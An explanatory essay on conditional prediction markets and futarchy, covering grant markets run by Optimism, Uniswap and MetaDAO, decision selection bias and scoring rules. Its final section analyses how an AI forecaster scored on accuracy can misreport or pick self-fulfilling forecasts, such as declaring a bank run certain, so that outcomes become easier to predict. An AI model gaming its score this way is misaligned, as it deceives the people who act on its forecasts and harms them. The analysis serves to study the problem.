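|---|---|---|---|---|
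| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 | Market |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 | Market |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 | Market |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Outside top 10 | Market |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Outside top 10 | Market |
| Silo | $41.2 million | 6 | 8 | Council |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 | Council |
| Reservoir Protocol | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 | Council |
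| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 | Council |
| QiDAO | Outside top 10 | Outside top 10 | 7 | Council |

A funder might want such a market to rank projects correctly, give an accurate forecast for each, or estimate how much growth the grant would cause. A market can do one of these well and the others badly. For example, if every forecast is $40 million too high, the ranking is still correct and the same projects win.

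### Did the market pick better projects than the council?

The market's top five grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. All eight projects on the two lists received grants of the same size, so this is a fair test of which method picked the faster growers. But two projects were on both lists, so only three on each list differ. Most of the difference in growth came from Balancer & Beets, which missed the council's top five by one point.

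The market picked the two projects whose TVL grew most. Five projects drawn at random from the 22 would include both about 4% of the time. The market also picked the worst performer of all the projects that either side selected. Optimism suggests that forecasters were more willing than a committee to bet on risky projects. Another explanation is that growth was measured in dollars, so anyone who favored large projects would tend to pick both big winners and big losers.

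The market ranked Rocket Pool first and the council ranked it second, but it ended the experiment with no Superchain TVL. Its grant was meant to get people to use Rocket Pool's currency in other projects, and those deposits apparently didn't count toward Rocket Pool's own total. Forecasters predicted growth of $59 million even though Butter's website displayed the exact definition of TVL.

Delegates who sat on the council objected to the comparison in a reply to the results. They wrote that the council's skill lies in finding applicants and examining their plans closely, but this time it had little more than names on a spreadsheet. They had left some of their own votes blank. They called the council "a poor control group for this experiment" and said a random selection would have been better. One of the organizers answered that Optimism had advised the council to handle these applications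 as it usually did and that any change was the council's decision, but either way the experiment didn't compare the market with the council at its best.

Optimism concluded that the market performed "at least as well" as the council. The results are encouraging, but they would have been very different if the council had given Balancer & Beets two more points.

### Predictions that were $200 million too high

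The market's forecasts were poor. It predicted total growth of about $239 million for its five winners. A reply to Optimism's results put the actual growth at about $31 million, which is consistent with Optimism's own estimate that the forecasts were roughly $200 million too high. The market's forecasts were also well above the projects' own predictions.

The starting forecast of $50 million probably explains much of this. The top ten forecasts all ended between $37 million and $59 million, while the five winners grew by an average of about $6 million. Traders would have had to push the prices down a long way, and they had little to gain from doing so. One participant complained on Optimism's forum that a separate allowance of play money for each project gave a "false sense of abundance", and suggested a single budget to divide among the projects.

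Some traders also had reasons to distort the prices. Participants pointed out that a project's team could easily coordinate bets in its own favor. One trader with only 100 play tokens said they hesitated to sell because the sale would have changed the top five. This is plausible because the fifth and sixth projects finished with prices of 0.41237 and 0.41201. On the market's scale, that gap equaled about $36,000 of predicted growth, far less than the forecasts' errors of tens of millions of dollars.

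### Looking for the grants' effect at the cutoff

Even with perfect forecasts of this kind, Optimism wouldn't have known where its money would do the most good. Suppose one project will grow by $20 million with or without a grant, and another will grow by $5 million with a grant and not at all without one. A perfect market would rank the first project higher, but only a grant to the second would increase growth. One participant worried that forecasters favored mature, well-known projects, which may need a grant least.

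In a follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tried to estimate the grants' effects using a regression discontinuity design, the method researchers applied to Wisconsin's dropout scores. Polynomial, in fifth place, and Silo, in sixth, had almost the same price, but only Polynomial won a grant from the market.

The grants had no statistically significant effect on TVL once the analysts allowed for how each project had been growing since December 2024. Before that adjustment, the grants seemed to raise TVL. Suppose a project was already adding $3 million a month before its grant and a rival was adding nothing. If both carry on as before, the first will gain $9 million more than the second over three months, and an analyst who simply compares the two will attribute all of it to the grant. Subtracting the earlier trends leaves no effect. Forecasters may have chosen projects that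 were already growing.

The analysis can't show that the grants did nothing, either. The estimated effect was still positive, and the study was too small to detect a modest one. It used 8,514 daily observations, but they came from only 22 projects, and more days of data on the same projects don't make up for having so few.

The comparison group had a more basic flaw. The analysis treats the 17 projects that didn't win the market's grants as if they received no grant, yet five of them, including Silo, got 100,000 OP from the council. So the two projects on either side of the cutoff received grants of the same size. If the grants worked, this would make their effect look smaller than it was.

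### Uniswap's market with real money

Four lending services, Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus, competed in Uniswap's July 2025 market for a $100,000 grant to attract deposits to Unichain. Traders bet from July 7 to July 11 using USDC, a digital currency worth a dollar. Uniswap Foundation's *Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1* (2025) then named Morpho the winner, and the bets paid out according to average total value locked (TVL) over the 30 days to August 10.

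Accounts of the rules differ. Geer (2025), in *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*, wrote that the grant would go to the service with the highest forecast total value locked (TVL). Under that rule, Morpho was an obvious favorite whatever the grant achieved, because it already had $128 million on Unichain while Compound had about $35 million, according to Compound's application, AlphaGrowth's *Unichain growth CFM 1* (2025).

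Bryan of AlphaGrowth, who traded in the market, described a different rule in RAC FM's *Chatting CFMs on Unichain wif Bryan & Kyle* (2025). He said each service had two markets, one forecasting its TVL with the grant and one without it, and the service with the biggest gap between the two forecasts won. The application form fits his account, because it asked for both forecasts. This would be a better rule than Optimism's, because the gap estimates the grant's effect on TVL.

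The gap is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the forecasts for a service are $185 million with the grant and $150 million without it. A supporter can bet the second forecast down to $130 million, which widens the gap from $35 million to $55 million. If the service then wins, the no-grant market is void and the supporter gets her money back. Bryan said he believed somebody at Morpho had done this. He gave no proof, and his firm was working for a rival, but Teschner and colleagues described the same weakness in their example of a manager choosing between two developers.

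Using real money didn't attract many people. Bryan counted about 28 traders, and he and his colleague Kyle thought hardly anyone outside the competing teams cared which service grew fastest. Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports $70,000 of trading. According to Uniswap Foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*, the foundation had set aside $100,000 in subsidies to encourage trading over two planned rounds. It had also committed $250,000 to Butter. Some of that paid for reusable software, but it was a lot to spend on awarding $100,000. The second round was supposed to award two grants of $400,000 in August, but Walsh's update, from the end of September, mentions only the first round.

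### Why Morpho's growth can't be credited to the grant

Morpho's TVL on Unichain averaged $207 million over the 30 days. In Morpho's application, Liam of the Morpho Association had forecast $185 million with the grant and $150 million without it. The $150 million was an applicant's guess, and under the rule that Bryan described, a low guess could help the applicant win. The $57 million difference between that guess and the actual average therefore doesn't reliably measure how much TVL the $100,000 grant brought in.

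Morpho was also paying depositors from other funds. Its *MIP 103* planned about $500,000 of rewards on Unichain over 12 weeks, half of it from a separate Uniswap Foundation grant. Any four consecutive weeks of that schedule paid between $120,000 and $210,000, more than the whole prize. By comparison, $100,000 spread evenly over $185 million of deposits for a month would raise depositors' annualized returns by only about 0.65 percentage points. The forecast for Morpho without the grant was supposed to account for the other rewards, but nobody knows whether it did so fully.

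The foundation had also been promoting Unichain as a whole. OAK Research's *Where does Uniswap (UNI) money go?* describes a plan to spend $21 million over three months on rewards across the network. Even if those payments ended before July, they would have brought in users who might later deposit money with Morpho.

Rising prices would also have increased Morpho's TVL. Bryan said the market could hardly have been better timed, because cryptocurrencies had risen so much over the previous two months. If half of Morpho's initial $128 million was in ether, for example, and ether rose by 40%, its TVL would reach about $154 million without new deposits.

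The measure could also count the same money more than once. Uniswap Foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category* states that TVL included borrowed funds. A user could deposit $100, borrow $80 against it and deposit the $80 too, adding $180 to the total. Morpho said in its application that it would use part of the grant to support this kind of repeated borrowing.

Walsh gives a figure of $140 million for Morpho in September. Many of the deposits may have left soon after they arrived, or the figure may just exclude borrowed funds. Meanwhile, Morpho's *MIP 116* proposed extending the rewards with up to 135,000 more Morpho tokens so that payments could taper off. To measure the effect of the grant itself, the foundation would have needed to give similar grants to many randomly chosen services, but it had only four applicants.

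### Choosing AI safety projects for MARS

Geodesic, an AI safety startup, used conditional markets in October 2025 to choose research projects for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS), a training program in Cambridge, England. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) lists nine proposals in three groups, each with its own mentors. Users of the play-money site Manifold bet on how each proposal would do if Geodesic chose it, and Geodesic chose the proposal in each group with the best forecasts.

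The forecasts covered five outcomes:

- a post on the forum LessWrong that gets at least 50 upvotes
- at least 150 upvotes, if there is a post
- a paper within nine months
- acceptance at a leading machine-learning conference, if there is a paper
- at least 10 citations within a year, if there is a paper

Geodesic averaged the five probabilities, and a Manifold user pointed out that this could favor a project that was unlikely to produce a paper. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and any paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of 10 citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but any paper is certain to achieve both. B has the higher average on these three outcomes, 73% against 60%, although A is twice as likely to end up with an accepted paper. Geodesic confirmed that B would win. It kept the simple average because traders could easily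 work out who was ahead, and because it thought such cases were unlikely, since it expected most teams to produce a paper.

MARS suited conditional markets better than the grants did in one respect. Lending services keep growing without a grant, but a student project probably won't happen unless it is chosen, so a forecast of its results if chosen is close to a forecast of what choosing it would cause. A reader asked whether Geodesic would make some choices at random, which protects against decision selection bias. Geodesic declined, arguing that the proposals were similar enough, and the mentors involved enough in the trading, to avoid this bias.

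Another reader worried that using upvotes as a target would encourage people to game LessWrong's voting system. Geodesic replied that the students and mentors gained nothing extra from upvotes, and that traders who bet on a low score would have the opposite incentive from those who bet on a high one.

The three winning projects examine whether AI models that fake agreement with their training keep their original goals, whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities, and whether models can resist applying what they learn beyond the tasks that humans oversee well. Geodesic's posts announce these choices but no results. The program began on December 1, 2025, so the deadline for papers passed in September 2026, but conference decisions could come as late as March 2027 and citation counts as late as September 2027. Geodesic cancelled the markets on the other six proposals,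 so the final results will show how accurate the forecasts were for the three winners, but not whether any rejected project would have done better.

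## Whether conditional prices show what a decision would cause

One of Robin Hanson's standard examples of a conditional market is a company considering whether to dismiss its chief executive. People trade the company's shares in two markets, one conditional on each decision, and the board compares the prices. Hanson's *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk, includes this example and lists decision selection bias as a potential problem.

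Suppose the shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses her. If it keeps her, they will be worth $140 if her new strategy works and $60 if it fails. Traders think the strategy has a 40% chance of working, so the expected value of the shares if the board keeps her is 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 60 = $92. If the board has to decide today, it should dismiss her.

But traders may expect the board to find out whether the strategy works before it decides. The board would then keep her only if the strategy works, so a share in the "kept" market would be worth $140. Buyers could ignore the $60 case, because the board would dismiss her and they would get their money back. The price would be $40 higher in the "kept" market than in the "dismissed" market, although on today's information the expected value of a share is $8 higher if she is dismissed.

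The price of $140 is a correct forecast of what the shares will be worth given that the board keeps her. But the board needs to know the average value that keeping her would cause, which is $92. If it waits for the news, it will decide correctly and the price will do no harm. Keeping her today because the price is high would be a mistake.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson presents a similar case with a continuous range of possible share values. He chose it as a worst case, and shows that the prices usually still favor the right decision when the two values are related in other ways.

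A shared cause can produce the same gap. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives the example of a 2016 US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, with seven equally likely situations. North Korea attacks an American city in two of them, and would do so whoever was president. Clinton wins in three situations and Bush in four, with one attack under each. Conditional markets would therefore put the risk of an attack at 33% under Clinton and 25% under Bush, even if every trader knew that the election made no difference to it. The prices differ because Kim Jong-un's survival in power affects both the election and the risk of an attack.

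Anders_H thought the prices would be right if the government committed to choosing the president by the market alone, because nothing else could then influence both the choice and the outcome.

### A market on two coins

The blogger Dynomight devised an example in which the market alone determines the decision and its prices are still misleading. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned the example into a real market in 2025.

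Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or never does, and there is a 59% chance that it always does. Traders bet on each coin by trading contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before trading ends, the organizer reveals which kind of coin B is. When trading ends, he flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price and cancels every bet on the other coin.

Anyone who wants heads and has to choose before the reveal should choose coin A. But a trader who buys coin B for 90 cents has little risk of losing money. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and she will make 10 cents. If B never lands heads, its price will collapse, the organizer will flip A instead, and she will get her 90 cents back.

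Manifold's users quickly bid coin B up to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. One user opened more markets based on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

The organizer would still choose well with this market, because the reveal comes before the decision. The organizer is certain to get heads if B is the good kind and has a 60% chance with A if it isn't, so the overall chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%. The inflated price would mislead only someone who acted on it before the reveal.

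Dynomight then proposed a version in which market prices might determine the decision early. Each day the organizer draws a random number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, he ends trading and flips the higher-priced coin immediately. If it is 2, he reveals what kind of coin B is. Otherwise he does nothing. The decision and the reveal are therefore equally likely to come first.

Assume for now that B has the higher price. If the decision comes first, the organizer flips B, so a bet on B stands. If the reveal comes first, the bet stands only if B always lands heads. The chance that it stands is

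0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795

The bet pays $1 whenever B is the good kind, which has a probability of 0.59. A fair price is therefore 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents.

Coin A is worth 60 cents, so B has the higher price. B's price also couldn't settle below A's. If traders expected an immediate decision to favor A, a bet on B would stand only if the organizer had already revealed B as the good kind, and the bet would then be worth a full dollar. When the decision comes first, the market therefore picks a coin with a 59% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance.

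A loss of one percentage point is trivial, but the same rules can produce a much larger one. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the good kind, its price would be 0.45/0.725, or about 62 cents, which would still put it ahead of coin A in an immediate decision.

The coin market's bias can also arise in real decisions, although Manifold's newsletter calls that market an artificial edge case. The newsletter compares it to gerrymandering, which is a real weakness of elections but not a reason to give up on them. It argues that people making real decisions almost never know the exact odds, and that hidden information about one option is rarely revealed just before the deadline. But the bias doesn't depend on exact odds, and a company choosing between an established software supplier and a start-up awaiting the results of a security audit is in much the same position. Traders can bet on the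 start-up knowing that they will probably get their money back if it fails the audit, so its price will be too high if the company decides before the results arrive.

The newsletter also describes a rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold's users used conditional markets to choose their moves against a user called Tumbles. They won 4–3, even though Tumbles knew his own moves and could bet in the markets until 12 hours before each round ended. Random play would win such a match half the time, so the win is very weak evidence that futarchy works.

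### Hanson's remedies in real organizations

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and that information influences the decision. His remedies are meant to prevent this sequence.

He would let people with inside information trade. If the person who made coin B could bet on it, her trades would push its price toward $1 or $0 before the organizer chose a coin. In companies, though, the law on inside information often hinders this, as it did with Google's acquisitions. The legal problem would be worse for directors who bet on their own company's shares before dismissing its chief executive. Insiders may also want a particular decision, as General Electric's founders did when they bought their own ideas.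 The board could publish what it knows instead, but it may have good reasons to keep a dismissal secret.

Hanson also recommends announcing exactly when the decision will be made and basing it on prices from a short period just before. Optimism did roughly this when it awarded grants based on the average price over a fixed 24 hours. News that came later couldn't affect the awards, so decision selection bias probably explains little of the error in its forecasts. But many decisions have no fixed date. For example, Google's managers could have changed their plans for hiring an executive at any point in the quarter.

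A fixed date also makes manipulation easier, which is why General Electric kept its closing time secret. But an unpredictable decision date made coin B overpriced in Dynomight's second market. So an organization has to judge whether to worry more about manipulators or about news that arrives while the market is open.

If the organization doesn't know when it will want to decide, Hanson suggests opening a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In the coin example, traders would put the chance of heads at 60% for A, 59% for B and 84% for waiting until the reveal, so the organizer would wait. A central bank can already wait by leaving its interest rate alone until the next meeting. A company would need a new market for every possible date, and each would need enough traders. Uniswap's market attracted only about 28 traders with real money at stake.

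### Deciding some cases at random

Hanson's last remedy is to make some decisions at random, because a random decision reveals nothing about what the decision maker knows. Adopting policies at random would be expensive, so he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have approved. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates of what happens with a change could still be biased.

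To remove the bias, the organizer would probably have to count bets only when the decision was random. Suppose an organization considers 1,000 proposals, the market approves half of them, and a rule randomly rejects 5% of those approved. That adds 25 random rejections to 500 ordinary ones. Traders betting on what happens after a rejection will think mainly about the 500 unless the organizer cancels their bets in those cases.

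*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, proposes a more thorough version. In most cases, chosen at random, the organization follows the market's recommendation and cancels all the bets. In the rest, it ignores the market, picks an option at random, and lets the bets stand. Under this rule, coin B would trade at 59 cents and coin A at 60, so the market would recommend the right coin.

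However, letting bets stand only when the organization chooses at random makes manipulation cheap. Suppose an organization chooses by coin toss in 10% of cases and otherwise follows the market, and a sponsor wants a $50,000 grant to go to her project instead of a rival. If she pushes her project's price to the top, she gets the grant in 90% of cases through the market, which is worth $45,000 to her on average. Her bets stand only when there is a coin toss and her project wins it, which happens 5% of the time, so she could lose $900,000 in those cases and still break even. A trader who bets against her also gets paid only 5% of the time, and has to tie up money for the other 95%. In principle a lender could supply that money cheaply, since the trader would need it in only one case in twenty, but someone would have to set up that service.

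Random decisions also suit some organizations much better than others. A school system with dozens of similar schools can randomize among them, as the trials of dropout warnings did. Optimism's market awarded five grants, so randomly rejecting 5% of them would have produced about one rejection in four such rounds. Dismissing a chief executive is a one-time decision, and shareholders are unlikely to accept making it at random. Geodesic declined to choose even student research projects at random.

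### Whether traders' beliefs can bias a binding market

Some critics of futarchy think the bias remains even if the market makes every decision and nobody outside it has better information. They argue that traders will come to treat approval of a proposal as a sign of how well the organization is doing, and that this belief can be self-fulfilling.

For example, a company might let a market decide whether to build a grand headquarters that would cost shareholders $5 a share and bring them nothing. Without it, the shares will be worth $120 if business is strong and $80 if it is weak, and the two are equally likely. Traders believe that the market tends to approve extravagant buildings when people have seen signs of strong business. People who see such signs therefore buy in the "approved" market, which makes approval more likely. If 70% of approvals come when business is strong and 70% of rejections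 when it is weak, the two prices are

approved: 0.7 × 115 + 0.3 × 75 = $103

rejected: 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 80 = $92

The shares are priced $11 higher if the building is approved, although the building makes them worth $5 less whether business is strong or weak. A trader who knew the building was a waste and therefore sold "approved" shares at $100 would lose $3 a share on average. Market prices could likewise favor rejecting a useful rescue plan, because approving it would suggest that the company was in trouble.

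The critics add that informed traders profit from such beliefs. A trader who learns that business is strong can put all her money into "approved" shares, knowing that those trades will probably stand, instead of splitting it between two markets. The bias is also worst when information is scattered among many people, which is when a company has the most to gain from a market.

This argument gets weaker as the decision approaches. Once everyone can see that the market is about to approve the building, they learn nothing new about the business from the approval, and the "approved" price should fall toward $95. "Rejected" shares may stay at $92 because traders expect the organizer to cancel those trades. But if the prices already reflect everything people know about the business, "rejected" shares are worth $100. A trader who realizes this can buy them until their price passes $95. The company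 then rejects the building, her trades stand, and she has paid less than $100 for shares worth $100. If she can't move the price far enough, she gets her money back.

The trader needs enough money to outbid everyone who thinks that rejection is a bad sign, and an internal company market may have no such trader. The critics are therefore right that letting the market decide doesn't guarantee that its prices show what a decision would cause, but they haven't shown that such markets usually choose badly.

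The evidence cited from real companies is thin. It comes from Ford's market on new car features, where traders overpriced the less popular ones, perhaps because they thought Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. But Ford tested every feature, so this explanation works only if the traders expected Ford to be selective.

### MetaDAO's record

MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain, uses conditional markets to make its decisions and provides the same system to others. People trade its currency, META, in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, a proposal takes effect automatically if the average "pass" price over the trading period is at least 3% higher than the "fail" price.

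According to Bankless, MetaDAO's market once approved destroying some of the organization's tokens against its team's wishes. mtnCapital, a fund that used the same system, closed and refunded its investors after its market approved the plan. The mtnCapital decision is fairly convincing because selection bias tends to inflate the price of the more uncertain option, as it did with coin B. Keeping the fund going was the more uncertain option, and traders still preferred a refund.

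MetaDAO's market has also resisted an attempt at manipulation. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports that Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of META below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to move the markets in his favor. Other traders bet against him, and the proposal failed. This is good evidence that MetaDAO's traders will oppose an obvious attempt to take its money, but not that its prices are free of selection bias, which can occur without manipulation.

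*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* shows how a proposer could exploit the bias. She asks an organization for $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if it joins and $100,000 if it doesn't, so on average the organization loses $280,000. But if traders expect the proposal to pass only if the exchange joins, they will price "pass" tokens as though the campaign were sure to gain $600,000. That gain is 2% of the organization's value, enough to meet a 2% threshold.

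The example exaggerates the bias, because some campaigns would also pass without the exchange and traders would allow for that. MetaDAO's 3% threshold would stop this proposal, but it would not stop one in which the exchange made the campaign worth $1.5 million, even though that campaign would still lose $220,000 on average.

Selection bias can also protect an organization. A reader replied to the post by describing a developer who asked Kleros, another crypto organization, to hire him at an inflated salary. The reader thought this might cost Kleros 1–2% of its value, but would have marked its currency down by 5–10% if the proposal had passed, because approval would have suggested that Kleros hired people for political reasons. If Kleros had that weakness whether or not the proposal passed, most of the markdown would reflect what approval revealed instead of what it caused, but the markdown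 would still have helped to defeat a bad proposal.

The post concludes that organizations need trusted reviewers to keep out vague or badly timed proposals. MetaDAO's key holders could do this. Blockworks, summarizing a company filing, reports that all decisions go through the markets, but that any three of the six key holders can remove or cancel a proposal. They could protect the organization from proposals like the marketing campaign, but they could also block proposals they dislike.

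None of this shows whether MetaDAO's markets lead to good decisions. For each proposal, MetaDAO's members see the price of META after a pass or after a fail, never both. They could compare proposals that narrowly passed the 3% threshold with those that narrowly failed, as researchers did with Wisconsin's dropout scores, but they would need a long record of similar proposals. That record may be slow to build. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* argues that the method is useful only for decisions big enough to move the currency's price. But use of the system is growing. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six new currencies launched through MetaDAO in the last quarter of 2025, compared with one in each earlier quarter.

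MetaDAO is also an easier test than most companies would be. The price of a cryptocurrency depends heavily on confidence, so a decision that traders see as a sign of strength may itself raise the price. A pump factory won't sell more pumps because it built a grand headquarters, even if traders see the building as a sign of strength.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

Selection bias can mislead a company even if every trader bets honestly. Conditional markets can also reward traders for lying. In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that if an organization always takes the option that a decision market rates best, no standard scoring rule can guarantee that traders earn the most by being honest. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) cites this result and still describes using market prices to make real decisions as a hard problem.

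*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with an example that Teschner and colleagues later used. A trader talks down developer B so that the manager hires A. Market prices imply a 60% chance of finishing on time with A and 80% with B, while an expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%.

Chen and colleagues proved that a payment formula can make honest forecasting an expert's best strategy if, and only if, every option has some chance of being chosen. If the manager will certainly not hire A, nobody can ever check a forecast about A. An expert who puts A's chance at 70% and one who puts it at 20% would then expect the same pay for the same report, so no formula could give both a reason to be honest.

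Giving each option a chance of being chosen isn't enough to reward honest forecasts. The manager must also divide each payment by the probability of the choice she made, so that gains and losses are larger when the choice was unlikely. Suppose she pays an expert $10,000 times the reduction in squared error, and hires the better-rated of two developers 90% of the time. B is the favorite. Before the division, an honest correction to A's forecast earns the expert $100 on average if A is hired. If the expert also lowers B's forecast to 69%, A becomes the favorite, but the expert loses $121 on average if B is hired. Without the division, lowering B's forecast raises the expert's average payment from $10 to $77.90. With the division, it turns an average gain of $100 into an average loss of $21.

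| How the manager hires and pays | Expected pay for honesty | Expected pay for lying about B |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the favorite | $0 | $100 |
| Hires the favorite 90% of the time, with ordinary payments | $10 | $78 |
| Hires the favorite 90% of the time, with payments divided by the probability | $100 | −$21 |

With honest forecasts, the manager hires A one time in ten, and the average chance of finishing on time falls from 80% to 79%. If finishing on time is worth $1 million, that costs her $10,000 on average. If she always followed the market and it misled her, she would hire A every time and have a 70% chance, which would cost her $100,000 on average.

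The payments are harder to accept. If the manager hires A, the honest expert receives $7,000 if the project finishes on time and pays $13,000 otherwise, for an expected gain of $100. Reducing the chance of hiring the less favored developer from 10% to 1% would make both payments ten times larger. Chen and colleagues prove that the organizer's possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

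The manager also has to keep her promise to follow the random draw. She will be tempted to ignore it when it picks the developer she expects to be slower, and traders who expect her to do so will go back to lying. Chen and colleagues call such a commitment "simply not credible behavior" for a manager. An outside body could make the draw in public, which might work for a large grant program but would be awkward for a company hiring one person.

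A manager who needs only a decision can avoid hiring at random. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that Othman and Sandholm's result applies to symmetric scoring rules, which treat every outcome alike, so a correct forecast of failure earns as much as a correct forecast of success. In a later paper, Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a decision maker can instead ask one expert to recommend an option and get an honest answer. In the simplest case, the manager promises the expert $1,000 if the project finishes on time, whoever does the work. The expert then recommends B. But the manager learns only which developer the expert prefers, and she loses the information that other people might have provided by trading.

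## What an AI forecaster is rewarded for when its forecasts are acted on

Developers usually reward an AI forecaster for accuracy rather than for how well a project turns out, because accuracy is easier to measure. They compare its forecasts with what happened and adjust the system to reduce its errors. Once people act on the forecasts, the system can reduce its errors either by forecasting better or by steering people toward decisions whose results are easier to forecast.

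### What squared error rewards

Squared error is a simple way to score forecasts of yes-or-no events. If a forecaster reports a probability f, her penalty is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't. If the true chance is p, her expected penalty is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 when the true chance is 50% and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or not to happen. If the forecast doesn't affect the event, the forecaster can't change the second term, so she does best by reporting the true chance, p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

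If the forecast does affect the event, she can also lower her penalty by making the event more predictable. For example, the committee funds the ordering system only if the forecast chance of success is above 50%. If the AI system reports 5%, the committee declines, and the expected error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it reports 70%, the committee funds the project, and the expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Both forecasts are correct given the decisions they lead to, but an AI system that picks its forecasts to minimize error will report 5%, and the project will go unfunded. If success is worth $1 million and funding costs $400,000, this leaves the company $250,000 worse off on average than funding the project would.

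The system scores better when the outcome is more predictable, whether that outcome is success or failure. If funding raised the chance of success to 97%, the expected error with funding would be only 0.029, and the system would score better by getting the project funded. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, also rewards predictable outcomes. With the original probabilities, its expected penalty is 0.20 for the unfunded project and 0.61 for the funded one.

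### When the best-scoring forecast is false

In the funding example the system at least tells the truth. When people react gradually, it usually scores best by misreporting. Suppose the manager of the late project adds staff with probability 1 − f, so that the chance of on-time delivery is 0.8 − 0.5f. Putting this in place of p gives an expected penalty of

0.8 − 2.1f + 2f²

which is lowest at f = 2.1/4, or 52.5%. The self-consistent forecast is 53.3%. If the system reports 52.5%, the true chance is 53.75%, so the report is 1.25 points too low. The gloomier forecast brings in slightly more staff, which moves the true chance further from 50% and makes the delivery date a little easier to predict.

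A distortion of 1.25 points is harmless, but others are much larger. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, but none has the lowest expected error.

| Published chance of a bank run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

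The system scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes a run 95% likely. An honest forecast of 10% would leave the bank fairly safe.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly at 0 or 100%. When a forecaster shifts a self-consistent forecast slightly to make the event more predictable, the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the shift, so it is negligible at first, while the gain from predictability grows in direct proportion to the shift. A small misreport therefore improves the expected score unless people ignore small changes in the forecast, as the funding committee does, or the true chance is exactly 50%.

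When forecasts are scored by squared error, the best-scoring report differs from the true chance by at most its distance from 50% multiplied by how many points the true chance moves for each point the forecast moves. In the staffing example, this limit is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points, exactly the error above. Companies should therefore worry most about confident forecasts that people react to strongly.

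For yes-or-no questions, a company can design a scoring rule that makes the misreporting as small as it likes, but the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues say this could mean paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly wherever the reward for accuracy was small, and it would still have a reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a similar model and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only for yes-or-no questions and particular kinds of reaction to the forecast.

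With three or more possible outcomes, such as early, on time and late, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated about 950 random reactions, each with five outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was about as far off as one that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. These were toy models, so the figure is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

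### Retraining on data the forecasts have changed

A system can be part of a feedback loop without choosing forecasts for their effects. The airline whose seat forecasts spiraled down fitted each new forecast to the latest sales and never considered what sales a different forecast would have produced.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that results from its use, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each possible model is scored on the data that its own use would produce. In the staffing example, 53.3% is stable and 52.5% is optimal. Repeated retraining would move a system from 52.5% to 53.3%.

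Retraining provably settles on a stable model if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and the error measure is suitably curved. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle, as happened with the manager's sharp cutoff. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. The funding committee's cutoff breaks the conditions too, and there a forecast of 70% is stable but far from the optimal forecast of 5%, which is also stable.

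Researchers disagree about which kind of model is better. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimal model "typically more desirable" because it has the lowest error. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts because they are honest and nobody has chosen them for their effects. The second view is more convincing for forecasts that guide decisions, since the lowest error in the funding example comes from underfunding good projects. But stability doesn't guarantee a good result, because retraining can also settle at 5%.

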